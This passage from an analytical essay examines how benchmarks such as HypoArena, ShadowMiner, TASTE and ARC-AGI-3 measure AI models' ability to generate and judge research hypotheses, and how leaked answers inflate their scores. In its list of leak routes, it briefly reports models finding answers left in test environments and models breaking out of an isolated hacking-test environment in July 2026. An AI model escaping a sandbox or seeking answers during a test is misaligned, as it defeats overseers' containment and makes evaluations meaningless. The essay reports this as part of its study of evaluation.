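Both answers are small explanations, and they have different consequences. Undoing the update will stop the rise if the update leaks memory, but it may change nothing if the services are deadlocked. HypoArena doesn't always require the model to state such consequences. In the accident cases, the model only has to list facts from the context that support each hypothesis, while in the research cases it gives a single hypothesis and a plan for testing it.

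Specialists checked 60 of the cases, 20 each from biomedicine, finance and social science, and passed 92% of them (80% in biomedicine). They found that every context allowed hypotheses other than the hidden one. It is harder to check what the choice of material gives away. GPT-5.4 had access to the answer when it chose the background, and for social science it had instructions to end the context at an unresolved tension, which researchers normally have to find themselves. A context can therefore pass the audit and still point to the right problem, like the adult who steers the conversation in Boden's example.

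### What HypoArena's scores reward

A model judge, Seed-2.0-Pro, reads the context and two competing answers and decides which is better. Its criteria include how well the hypotheses fit the facts, how much insight they add and how distinct they are. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, because judges often favour whichever answer comes first. A statistical model by Roger Davidson then turns these verdicts into ratings. If two competitors have strengths a and b, the first one wins with probability

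a / (a + b + θ√(ab))

where θ determines how common ties are. Zhong and colleagues also entered the hidden hypothesis from the source document as an anonymous competitor, and repeated the whole contest with a second judge, MiMo-V2-Pro. The table shows some of the 16 competitors.

| Competitor | Rating, first judge | Matches won, first judge | Rank, first judge | Rank, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
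| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1654 | 71.3% | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1653 | 71.4% | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1631 | 70.7% | 3 | 3 |
| Hypothesis from the source | 1591 | 57.8% | 4 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1583 | 58.2% | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1582 | 59.1% | 6 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1394 | 20.7% | 14 | 13 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1290 | 9.2% | 16 | 16 |

Three models beat the hypotheses that the experts had actually put forward, but the experts' rank depends heavily on how the answers are judged. The experts came fourth with one judge and seventh with the other. When the first judge scored each answer out of five instead of comparing pairs, they came first. The order of the models is much more stable, and human experts mostly agreed with it. Nobody tested the models' hypotheses. Published hypotheses have usually been through an experiment or an investigation, but a comparison of the texts alone gives them no credit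 for that.

There is some evidence that the judge responds to quality. The machine learning cases come from papers submitted to the ICLR conference, and the accepted papers' own hypotheses rated 47 points higher than those of the rejected papers. That difference is small compared with the 364 points between the best and worst models.

The judge's instructions are a bigger problem for measuring conjecture. One of them reads, "Naming entities NOT in the context is speculation." This is sensible advice for an accident investigator, but some scientific discoveries involved naming such entities. Astronomers explained the irregular orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, Neptune, and Planck proposed packets of energy. A model with a talent for this kind of creative abduction might lose points for using it. HypoArena therefore mostly measures how well a model reasons from the facts it has.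 A high score is good evidence of that ability and makes it harder to claim that models only repeat familiar phrases.

The scores can also miss ideas that a model had before answering. In a second version of the test, models could use analytic techniques, such as comparing rival hypotheses against each piece of evidence, before they answered. This raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 88 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by almost 60. In some of the logs, models developed several plausible lines of reasoning but left most of them out of the final answer.

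### Guessing what the authors wrote

Other benchmarks reward a system for recovering the published idea. *ShadowMiner v1* (Choi, 2026) describes one, AI Idea Bench 2025, in which a system receives five papers that a target paper cites and has to produce the target paper's idea. ResearchBench, which Zhong and colleagues compare with their own benchmark, breaks discovery into smaller tasks, including finding the "inspiration" that turns existing background into a new hypothesis. For backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, the background would be multi-layer models and the inspiration would be the chain rule from calculus.

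Marking is easier with a published answer, but the question then already contains much of the discovery. Researchers cited those five papers in the target paper, out of thousands, because they turned out to matter. The chain rule's usefulness for training a network is also easier to recognise when the rule is on a list of candidates.

A more basic objection is that the score measures how predictable an idea was. Suppose half of all research groups would try the most obvious approach to a problem, and the rest would split among nine others. A system that always names the obvious approach will match the published paper about half the time, while one that finds an eleventh approach, better than the other ten, will never match it. Choi rejected AI Idea Bench partly because it gives a low score to any idea missing from the target paper, even if other papers contain it.

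In Choi's own test, a hypothesis can match any later paper. Choi tested ShadowMiner, a system that extracts facts from AI papers and looks for gaps, such as a method that nobody has tried on a dataset that similar methods use. The language model GLM-4.7 then turns the gaps into hypotheses. Choi gave the system only literature from before 1 January 2026 and had OpenAI's model o3 compare each hypothesis with up to five papers from roughly the next nine months. Of 103 hypotheses, 40 (39%) matched a later paper. The rate ranged from 17% to 67% across topics.

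The result depends on what counts as a match. When Choi asked GPT-5 to check the 40 matches, it confirmed only 18, which would lower the rate to 17%. The first judge matched only 1 of the 103 hypotheses when the papers came from an unrelated topic, so it wasn't accepting everything. The two judges seem to require different degrees of similarity between ideas.

Counting a match with any later paper helps an unusual idea only if someone else publishes it soon. Before the search for matches, a panel of models labelled each hypothesis as "new" or as already present in the literature. Of the hypotheses labelled as already present, 12 of 21 (57%) matched a later paper, compared with 24 of 71 (34%) of those labelled new. This difference could be chance (p = 0.054), and Choi suggests that hypotheses in a busy field may match more often because the field produces more papers. One model on the panel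 was released in April 2026 and may have been trained on some of the later papers. But given the design, one would expect new hypotheses to match less often. If a system had proposed Einstein's equivalence principle in January 1906, it would have matched nothing published in the next nine months.

*Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (2026) presents another system scored against later papers. In one successful example, the system combined ideas from four papers published before November 2024 into a hypothesis about training language models on human preferences. A paper with a similar idea appeared in February 2026. Anticipating a field by 15 months is useful and probably takes more than copying, but later researchers had converged on the same four ideas, so the field was already moving towards this combination.

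ShadowMiner's hypotheses also have a limited form. Each predicts that doing A will improve B and proposes a way to check, but it doesn't have to include a reason why A would work. A system could predict many successful combinations without explaining any of them, much as the Babylonians predicted eclipses.

### How answers leak

Leaks can raise a score a lot even if they affect a minority of the questions. If a model gets a fraction a of the leaked questions right and a fraction b of the others, and a fraction f of all questions has leaked, then

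score = f × a + (1 − f) × b

Suppose that 30 of 100 questions have leaked, and that a model answers 80% of those correctly but only 20% of the rest. Its score is 24 + 14 = 38%, nearly twice its real ability of 20%, and it would rank above a model that hasn't seen any of the answers and can solve 30%. Knowing how many questions leaked isn't enough to correct the score. In this example, the same score could reflect a real ability as low as 11%, if the model got every leaked question right, or as high as 38%, if the leaks didn't help.

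An answer can reach a model in several ways:

1. The text itself. The paper or the test item is in the training data.

2. A paraphrase. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, cite an experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a model with 13 billion parameters to the level of GPT-4 on those tests. Software that looks for matching sequences of words misses such overlaps.

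3. An earlier version. A journal article may have appeared as a preprint a year before. Of Choi's 40 matches, 13 were with papers whose recorded date was that of a journal or conference volume. Counting only papers from a preprint server that records when a text first became public leaves 27 matches out of 103, or 26%.

4. The idea without the paper. A model may have absorbed the idea from a talk, a blog post or a discussion among researchers. It may also have read the evidence that the paper relies on. HypoArena uses accident reports released since 2025, for example, but newspapers usually cover a serious accident long before the official report.

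5. An answer found during the test. A model with internet access can look up the paper, and a model without it may find the answer in files that somebody left in the test environment. In July 2026, models in a hacking test even broke out of their isolated environment, although accounts differ on whether they reached the answers.

Angulo and colleagues add a subtler problem, in which the question is new but follows a familiar pattern. Many machine learning papers apply a known method to a known problem, so a model can write a plausible hypothesis by filling in that template. The usual precaution of keeping test items secret stops only the direct leaks in the first two groups. They also point out that nobody can certify in advance that a model won't find a benchmark's answers during the test, because this depends on what the model does in each run, so somebody has to read the logs every time.

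Date limits are inexact, partly because companies don't always disclose when a model's training data ends. Choi used the release date of GLM-4.7 instead, which is safe because release comes after training. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026) likewise uses the month of release for two recent models and notes that such dates don't reveal the true cutoffs. Publication dates can also be wrong. One of Choi's 40 matches was an older paper that a database had indexed again under a later date. The software also dated papers to 1 January when only the year was known, which let some later papers into the search of existing work and affected eight other hypotheses. *Evidence-Grounded Frontier Mapping and Agentic Hypothesis Generation in Nanomedicine* (2026) avoids the second problem by assuming the last possible day. However, its historical literature ends in 2019, and hiding later papers from a system's search doesn't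 remove what its language model learned from them in training.

HypoArena has a similar weakness. Its date limits apply to the source documents, so a model trained late enough could have read some of them. It sets no date limit for the computer failures, on the grounds that each one is unusual and unlikely to appear word for word in the training data. This argument addresses only word-for-word leaks. Many of the accounts come from well-known public collections, and a model that has read an engineer's summary of a failure could give the answer without having seen the original text.

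The pairwise contest limits how much leaked answers can distort the results. A model that remembered the source's hypothesis and repeated it would earn about the same rating as the source, which came fourth. This would greatly raise a weak model's rating, but it can't explain why three models did better than the source.

### Copied ideas

Specialists can look for the source of a particular idea even when nobody knows what a model has read. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts in language technology 50 research documents written by AI systems. They had generated 36 of the documents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and taken the other 14 from examples published by earlier projects. They told the experts to assume that the documents were plagiarised and to search for the originals, using only papers available by April 2024, the model's training cutoff.

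The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method corresponds step by step to one or two earlier papers). A 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the researchers behind the suspected sources, who confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. Including cases where the researchers couldn't be reached, the total was 18, or 36%. The experts considered only two documents completely original.

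One of the confirmed cases was a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a method for estimating how sure a language model is of its answers. Each step had a counterpart under a different name in a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin and colleagues. The paper's weighted adjacency matrix, a table of how similar the answers are to each other, appeared in the proposal as a "resonance graph". Expert reviewers in an earlier study had missed the overlap, probably because their task was to rate the proposal's novelty rather than to find its source.

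Software also missed many copies. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers and tested whether models could detect them. Given the copy and the original together, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o recognised about 89% of the copies. When they had to find the original with an academic search engine, Claude caught 51% and GPT-4o 69%. The commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin and the research tool OpenScholar caught none of the 36 copies they were given. So the main difficulty is finding the original among millions of papers.

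The study shows that a proposal that looks new may contain an old idea, but its bearing on the ability to conjecture is less clear. The system that wrote the proposals began by retrieving related papers, so some of the copying may have come from its search rather than its training. A close match also doesn't prove copying, since people often arrive at the same idea independently. The experts did not examine any human-written proposals under the same instructions. Readers looking for unacknowledged borrowing would surely find it in some of those too, and without knowing how often, we can't tell whether 24% is unusually high. However, the experts had limited time, so they may have missed some sources.

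The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may copy less. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that the problem is built into how language models work. Because models can reproduce passages from their training data word for word, the paper expects them to reproduce ideas in new words too. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how often models do this, and developers of research systems rarely provide figures. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 such systems and found that developers had reported a method for checking novelty for only 38% of them.

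A better check would repeat the search for sources on the hypotheses that win in a benchmark like HypoArena. Specialists would review hypotheses by both models and people, without knowing which were which, and would earn a reward for every earlier source they found. If they traced the models' best ideas to earlier work much more often than the people's, the models' high ratings would be weak evidence that they can conjecture.

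## Who can judge an untested idea

A literature search can show that an idea isn't new, but not that a new idea is good. Proposing research ideas is an open-ended task, with no fixed list of right answers, and part of the work is deciding what would count as a good one. Until somebody tests the ideas, an examiner has to rely on opinions. HypoArena used a language model's opinions. Other researchers have asked scientists, who know more but often disagree.

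### A survey of 6,749 scientists

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to rate hypotheses about puzzles from their own papers. James Evans's group at the University of Chicago first released the study in June 2026 as *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*.

The group collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the hypotheses from each paper and wrote a separate summary of the background and the puzzle the paper addressed. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses from the summaries alone, each giving as many for a paper as its authors had. Two annotators checked 300 of the summaries for hints about the direction of the authors' hypotheses. One found no hint in 92% of them, and the other found none in 82%.

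The group asked 112,101 authors to each rate five of the models' hypotheses from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue them. About 6% (6,749) took part, and 5,259 of these provided the 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

The researchers who rated the models' hypotheses were unusually well informed, since they had written their own papers on the puzzles and hardly anyone had thought more about them. But they had already committed to an answer and seen their own results, and they knew a model had written the hypotheses. They didn't rate any hypotheses by other scientists, so their ratings can't show whether the models' ideas were better or worse than people's.

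### Does AI lack the imagination to diverge or negate?

One of the two claims in the original title is that AI doesn't diverge, meaning that different models propose much the same ideas. Bao and colleagues tested this by converting each hypothesis into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and measuring how close the lists were for hypotheses about the same puzzle. The 19 models that didn't reason before answering gave very similar hypotheses. The seven reasoning models gave much more varied ones, as diverse as those of the human authors.

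So this half of the title is wrong about reasoning models, the ones people now use for difficult work. The diversity measure is also crude. "Gut bacteria shorten a fly's life" and "gut bacteria lengthen a fly's life" would probably count as similar, although they contradict each other. A model could also raise its score by proposing absurd causes.

The claim that AI doesn't negate is about null hypotheses, which predict no effect. The human authors proposed at least one for 0.8% of the puzzles, and nearly all of the models did so for less than 0.4%. When the human authors proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did in 90.6% of cases. One puzzle was how the political mix of people's social media feeds over six months affects their feelings towards the opposing party. The human authors predicted no effect, on the grounds that hostility towards the other party comes from stable identities.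 GPT-4o predicted that seeing more of the other side would reduce hostility. OpenAI's o3 predicted that it would reduce hostility among weak partisans but increase it among strong ones.

The models do sometimes propose that an effect doesn't exist. Studies disagree about whether gut bacteria lengthen or shorten the lives of fruit flies. The small model Gemma 3 12B suggested that the bacteria have no effect on lifespan when all the flies absorb the same nutrients, which would explain the conflicting results.

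People proposed null hypotheses for eight puzzles in a thousand and the models for fewer than four, a real but small difference. If proposing so few shows a lack of imagination, people lack imagination too. People also had an advantage because they wrote their papers after seeing the results, and some may have presented a failure to find an effect as something they had predicted. The gap remained when the models got more of the paper's introduction or could search the web, but neither would have given them access to unpublished results.

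A model that prefers positive hypotheses can still make testable guesses. An experiment can refute "A increases B" by showing that B stays the same. The preference matters more when an expected effect doesn't exist. In 1903, the right hypothesis about N-rays was that they didn't exist, but a model that rarely considers this kind of answer would probably have proposed another property of the rays.

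The newer title, which claims that AI rarely says no, fits the evidence better. However, this finding comes from an automatic classifier that counted the null hypotheses, not from the thousands of scientists, who rated other things. The models were also fairly old by the end of 2026, as the newest date from 2025.

Bao and colleagues also examined the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share that didn't report an absent effect had been falling, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The rise may be related to AI, but the data don't show which authors used it or whether it influenced their hypotheses.

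### Scientists prefer ideas like their own

When a scientist rated a hypothesis one point more probable than their average, their willingness to pursue it rose by 0.31 points. An extra point of novelty raised it by only 0.12. Similarity to the scientist's own hypothesis still mattered after Bao and colleagues controlled for all these ratings. An increase of 0.1 in similarity, on a scale where 1 means practically the same text, raised willingness by 0.13 points, slightly more than an extra point of novelty did.

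Scientists may prefer ideas close to their own work for practical reasons rather than vanity, since they already have the equipment and training to pursue them. But this preference makes willingness to pursue an idea a poor measure of its creativity, because the ideas that differ most from existing work start at a disadvantage. Senior scientists were also less willing to pursue the models' hypotheses, although they didn't rate them as less novel, feasible or probable. Some may have had no time, and others may not have wanted to work on a machine's idea.

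### Model judges

Using models as judges would avoid some of these problems and cost much less. Bao and colleagues had three models rate the same hypotheses and compared the results with the scientists' ratings. The correlation never exceeded 0.35, so the models' ratings accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The judges gave nearly everything a fairly good mark and rarely used the ends of the scale. They also rated the models' hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. If a judge has learned from much the same texts as the model it is judging, both may have learned the same standard for what sounds original.

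How often the judges agreed with the scientist depended on how the question was asked. The group took pairs of hypotheses that a scientist had rated differently and checked which of them the judges scored higher. On novelty, the judges matched the scientist's preference for only 30% to 43% of pairs, worse than guessing, apparently because they often gave both hypotheses about the same score. When the group asked them directly which was better, they matched it for 53% to 61%. But their answers changed when the hypotheses appeared in the other order, or when the group asked whether one was worse instead of whether the other was better.

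Model judges can also undervalue novelty. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which models reviewing papers focused more on technical validity and less on novelty than expert reviewers did. An examiner therefore can't correct for a single known bias, and has to check each judge against human judgments on the specific task.

Training helps models match scientists' judgments. Bao and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on scientists' preferences. In 69% of cases, the biology version picked the hypothesis that a scientist considered more novel. For comparison, the group calculated that reviewers of conference papers agree 61% of the time about which of two papers is better.

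The reviewers scored finished papers, mostly in computing, while the model predicted biologists' preferences from a prompt that included each biologist's own ideas. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the model judges novelty better than people do. The model's result does show that scientific taste is partly predictable, but a model that learns today's taste will also learn the mistakes in it.

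### What happened when people tried the ideas

One way to check an opinion about an idea is to carry the idea out. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) first collected opinions. They recruited over 100 language technology researchers to write new research ideas and to review ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Their AI system searched the literature, wrote 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The reviewers rated the system's ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible than the researchers' ideas.

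This result could count against the missing-ability claim, since the experts were trying to be original and a machine apparently beat them. But the reviewers had read only proposals. In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea by either an expert or a model, and reviewers then scored the results. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the changes in the average scores:

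| Score | Change for model ideas | Change for expert ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone tried the ideas, the models' ideas scored 6.00 on expected effectiveness, compared with 4.83 for the experts' ideas. Afterwards, the scores were 4.13 and 4.78. The models' scores fell significantly more than the experts' on all four measures, so their lead disappeared. The evidence that the experts' ideas were better in the end is weaker, because the final difference in effectiveness was not statistically significant.

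The reviewers had overestimated the models' ideas in particular, since most scores for the experts' ideas hardly changed. Reviewers are probably stricter once they can see results and no longer have to guess whether an idea will work, but that applied to both groups. The way the system chose its ideas may have contributed. A program that picks the most impressive of several thousand proposals will select some that are good and some that only look good, and a reviewer who reads only the proposal may also struggle to tell them apart.

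The fall in novelty scores is the strangest part, because a failed experiment doesn't make an idea less new. Perhaps the reviewers recognised a familiar method once it was written out in full, as Gupta and Pruthi's experts did when they searched for sources, or perhaps disappointing results made the idea seem less original. Either way, the first novelty scores didn't measure only novelty.

The follow-up removes the first study's best evidence that models were more creative than experts. It doesn't show that models can't conjecture, since their ideas ended up scoring about the same as the experts'. Most of the scores also measure how well a method works, and a method can work without anyone being able to explain why.

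Carrying out every idea is expensive, so some researchers look for cheaper signs of success. *TastyBench* asks models to predict how quickly a paper will gather citations, measured as

V(t) = dC/dt

where C is the total number of citations at time t. This requires no expert raters. But people can cite only what somebody has published, and a modest paper in a crowded field may gain citations faster than an original one that few people are ready to use.

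### TASTE

Models can't do much research alone unless they can recognise which of their ideas are good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this ability in AI safety, using 135 research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests don't cover. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers scored each proposal, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

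Before discussion, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher had the same preference 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing. After the researchers discussed the proposals and revised their scores, overall agreement was 49%. It was higher, at 68%, in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the first researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

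For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored with strong confidence and at least two points apart. They also limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer on these pairs 77% of the time. A more common calculation gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs.

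The best of the 19 models compared, Claude Fable 5, matched the chosen answer on 60% of the pairs. That score is consistent with guessing, because if all 19 had guessed, the best would have scored about 60% on average by luck.

Some results suggest that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and rose by the same amount when it scored the proposals one at a time. It also got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but did much worse on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. The models often focused on how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs.

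None of the other models clearly did better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score was about 41%, which may be bad luck with so few pairs. A much lower score would mean that a model has different taste rather than no taste, because it reliably chooses what the researchers reject.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objects that neither the researchers nor the model had enough time. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and apparently couldn't search the web. The criticism is fair, because people who decide which projects to fund would normally want to look up what others have already tried. So the test shows that models are bad at predicting researchers' quick judgements, but not how well either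 would do with a week to think.

### How much agreement a score needs

When raters disagree, even a perfect judge can't get a perfect score. Suppose that one of two ideas really is better, and that each rater picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The conference reviewers agreed 61% of the time, which gives p ≈ 0.73. A judge who always picked the better idea would therefore score only 73% on a test that used one such reviewer's choices as the answer key. The 77% agreement in TASTE gives p ≈ 0.87. On these assumptions, a model that scored 95% on TASTE would have learned to copy the researchers' errors. On the same assumptions, Fable 5's score of 60% corresponds to picking the better proposal about 64% of the time.

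More raters help if their mistakes are independent. If nine people are each right 73% of the time, the majority will be right more than 90% of the time. So a study can reliably find that experts prefer one large set of ideas to another, even though a single expert's score for a single idea means little.

Adding more raters doesn't correct a mistake that all of them make. Asked to explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, a panel of nineteenth-century astronomers would probably have preferred an unseen planet, Vulcan, to the proposal that Newton's theory was wrong. They would have agreed closely, and a test based on their ratings would have given a lower score to anyone who correctly doubted Newton's theory.

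Choosing only the cases where raters agree makes this worse. Doing so is sensible in TASTE, which is meant to measure whether models can stand in for experienced researchers. But in a test of creativity, it would remove the ideas that divide experts, and important new ideas are often among them. If the test kept those ideas, its answer key would be little better than random, because the experts disagree about them.

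This makes ratings weak evidence for or against the missing-ability claim. Its defenders can say that a highly rated idea merely suits current taste, and its critics can say that an unusual idea was rated low because it doesn't. Examiners could learn more from raters by asking them to predict the result of an experiment, such as which of two ideas will work, and then testing both. A rater who disagreed with everyone else would get credit for being right, and examiners would learn whose opinion to trust about ideas that are impractical to test.

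## Finding hidden rules in artificial worlds

An examiner who invents a world knows its laws, so can judge guesses about it without asking experts. A model can't have read those laws, because nobody has published them, but it may have practised on similar worlds. The ARC Prize Foundation noticed this in an earlier version of its ARC-AGI tests, which used puzzles with coloured grids and stored each colour as a number. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 matched the numbers to the right colours in its reasoning, although its prompt didn't explain the code or mention the test. Its training had apparently included a lot of ARC puzzles.

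François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize foundation, thinks of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. The foundation would call a system an AGI if it could learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. Explanations aren't part of this definition, so Chollet and Deutsch are looking for different things. But the foundation's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games without instructions, and players have to work out why things happen in them.

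### How ARC-AGI-3 works

There are 135 games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours, and on each turn presses one of a few keys or clicks on a square. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only basic notions, for example that objects persist, things can fall or bounce, and some objects pursue goals.

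The designers want to test four abilities:

- Exploration: trying actions to get information that the game doesn't volunteer.
- Modelling: turning what happened into general rules that predict what will happen next.
- Goal-setting: working out what to aim for.
- Planning and execution: finding a series of actions that reaches the goal, and changing it when something unexpected happens.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If people need h actions to complete a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

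(h / a)²

If people need 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 50 gets 4%. The official test stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as people need. A model that beats people can earn slightly more than 100% on a level. (The paper's text puts the maximum at 115%, but its equation squares the limit of 1.15, which would allow 132%.)

Later levels count for more. Suppose a game has five levels, and people need 10, 20 and 30 actions for the first three. A model needs 10, 25 and 60, and then gets stuck. Its scores for the three levels are 100%, 64% and 25%, and its score for the game is

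(1 × 100% + 2 × 64% + 3 × 25% + 4 × 0% + 5 × 0%) / 15 ≈ 20%

The foundation tested 486 members of the public to measure human performance, but it has described the resulting baseline in two ways. For the official scores, *ARC-AGI-3* ranks everyone who completed a level by their number of actions and takes the "upper median", which is the third person out of four or five. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with the ordinary median of those who completed the level. The two medians are identical when the number of people is odd and usually close when it is even.

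More importantly, both baselines leave out everyone who failed to complete the level. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation accepted a game if at least two of them finished it. So the foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one, though a typical person would probably fail some of them.

### How the models of early 2026 failed

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for the next versions, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, and examines 160 of their replays to find out why they did so poorly.

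Most often, the models noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket in the right direction and dip it in paint to recreate a picture. By the sixth step, Opus 4.7 had found the actions that turned and dipped the bucket, but it never combined them into a plan. The models also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Frogger. GPT-5.5 played one game as if it were Breakout, although the game was about combining keys.

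A third kind of failure is especially relevant to explanation because Opus first succeeded with a wrong one. It completed the first level of a game in 37 actions. It wrongly described a click as teleporting the character, but the level was so easy that this idea still led to the right moves. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and never recovered. Someone who had seen only the first level would have concluded that Opus understood the game.

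The two models also failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle quickly on a false theory. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, including correct ones, but didn't commit to any. In a game with mirrored movement, it mentioned the mirroring and then went on to consider Tetris, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. So GPT-5.5 could come up with the right conjecture but failed to recognise it, which is closer to the weakness Sutton describes than to the one Zahavy describes. The observations of GPT-5.5 come from a special mode that asked it to explain itself, since it didn't show its reasoning in the official test.

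### From 0.43% to 99.9%

Scores then rose quickly. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) lists 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

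OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the higher score, 99.9%. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that people widely compared this score with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. According to a comment by intenex on the forum Hacker News, OpenAI estimated that Sol would score about 30% with the newer harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
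|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (OpenAI's estimate) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Constantin's title overstates the harness's role. Astra did score 96.7% in the newer harness with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the standard one. But if OpenAI's estimate for Sol is right, Astra does more than three times as well as Sol with the same harness. The newer harness also contains no advice about the games, unlike some earlier ones, which researchers designed around a few of the public games. One of those earlier harnesses raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a harness that lets a model do the same seems fair, although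 ARC Prize believes a future AGI should manage without it.

In the newer harness, with maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI systems could complete the games. Fewer actions means fewer experiments, so this is evidence that Astra didn't simply try everything. However, the score doesn't include how much reasoning Astra did. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that part of the test, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempted game.

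Chollet was surprised as well. In the same Hacker News discussion, another user quotes him as saying that he had expected a leading model to master the test in about a year, depending on how much developers targeted it. It took six months, "about 2x faster than I anticipated". Pixel Magazine reports that he also brought forward his forecast for AGI, but the quoted remark is only about the benchmark. Targeting matters because Astra's score would be weaker evidence of how it deals with something unfamiliar if OpenAI had trained it on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize's results don't show whether that happened. The designers tried to make such practice less useful by giving the private games different mechanics from the public ones.

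### Does Astra explain the games?

Astra developed its own shorthand for its notes. One note begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", which gives the level and the position of a rotating part. Another, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists changes to two mechanisms in the order Astra planned to make them. A third gives the turn, the player's coordinates, which way the player is facing and what it is carrying.

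These notes mostly record where things are and what to do next, and wouldn't by themselves show that Astra had explained anything. But ARC Prize reports that Astra also wrote the games' mechanics as logical rules. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who has argued for nearly ten years that AI needs such explicit models, saw the result as vindication. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and that he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

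The best evidence of explanation comes from a separate experiment, in which Astra could also write and run programs. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra started with a program for finding its way through, added rules for combat, and then added a model of how the patrols moved. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. This is very close to Popper's conjecture and refutation, on a small scale. The people ARC Prize tested had no such tools, so their results can't be fairly compared with Astra's, but the experiment reveals much more than a score does about what Astra was doing.

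Astra's developers didn't design the private games, so Popper's objection that the makers of an "induction machine" would have to define its world beforehand doesn't apply well here. Astra had to find out for itself which coloured squares formed an object and which changes mattered.

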